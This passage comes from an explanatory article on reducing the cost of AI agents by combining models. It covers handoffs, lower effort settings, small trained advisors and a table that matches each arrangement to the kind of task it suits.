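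A handoff also gives up the strong model's final check, which brought ARIA its largest estimated gains on SWE-bench.

### The strong model at lower effort

The simplest alternative is to run the strong model alone at a lower effort setting. This leaves one transcript and one cache, with no need to decide when to call another model or delegate work to it.

Raising effort from the second-highest setting to the maximum is often poor value. Martin reports that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Fable 5.1 scored about 53% at low effort for $0.30 per question and about 61% at maximum effort for $2.23. That final step from the second-highest setting raised the cost by 46% and the score by half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs.

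Effort can also be set too low. The model may then answer from the first search result it finds or skip a check it would normally make, and its work still looks finished. An advisor's final check could catch such mistakes, but a higher effort setting could too, so a developer should compare the cost of both.

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Fable 5.1 costs twice as much as Opus 5 per output token, but Cognition measured its cost per FrontierCode task at $2.68, compared with $3.51 for Opus 5. Fable used a third fewer tokens, and rereading stored tokens cost less.

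Combining models can still work better than running a single model at lower effort. Li and colleagues tested single models at several effort levels on DeepSWE and found that some handoffs between models gave a better balance of success and cost than any of the single-model settings.

### A small advisor for a strong model

In Advisor Models, the usual roles are reversed, and a small model advises a strong one that does the work. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, used this method to adapt commercial models whose weights they couldn't change. The small model writes advice for each task and is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards advice that leads the large model to a good result. To save money, the researchers had each advisor advise a cheap model during training, then paired it with a strong one.

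On tax calculations, GPT-5.2 first attempted each problem, and the advisor read the attempt before commenting. The advice raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, though on only 25 test problems. In software tasks, advice every five steps reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3 without lowering its success rate.

Training was essential. Before it, the tax advisor lowered the accuracy of the cheap model it advised from 64.8% to 52.0%. The advisor also has to learn something the strong model doesn't know. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, GPT-5 was already close to a human expert and gained only 1.6 points. The method is therefore a way to add specialised knowledge, such as the rules of a particular office, to an already capable model.

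### Matching the arrangement to the task

An advisor makes most sense when the cheap model can handle nearly all of the work but makes occasional mistakes that a stronger model would notice from the transcript. It also suits tasks that the cheap model has to run for another reason, such as speed. If the cheap model can't run the task at all, a stronger model can still delegate parts of it to the cheap one.

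| Feature of the task | Arrangement it favours |
|---|---|
| The strong model needs only a few turns | Strong model alone, at the lowest effort that works |
| The opening request shows how hard the task is | Router |
| A program can check the finished result cheaply and reliably | Cascade |
| There is a lot of searching, reading and testing | Delegation, with the strong model making the changes |
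| The work splits into independent parts | Delegation to several workers |
| A long routine stretch follows the difficult part | Handoff |
| The cheap model does well but delivers some work with faults it hasn't noticed | Advisor, with a call kept for the final check |
| The strong model lacks specialised rules, and graded examples exist | Small trained advisor |
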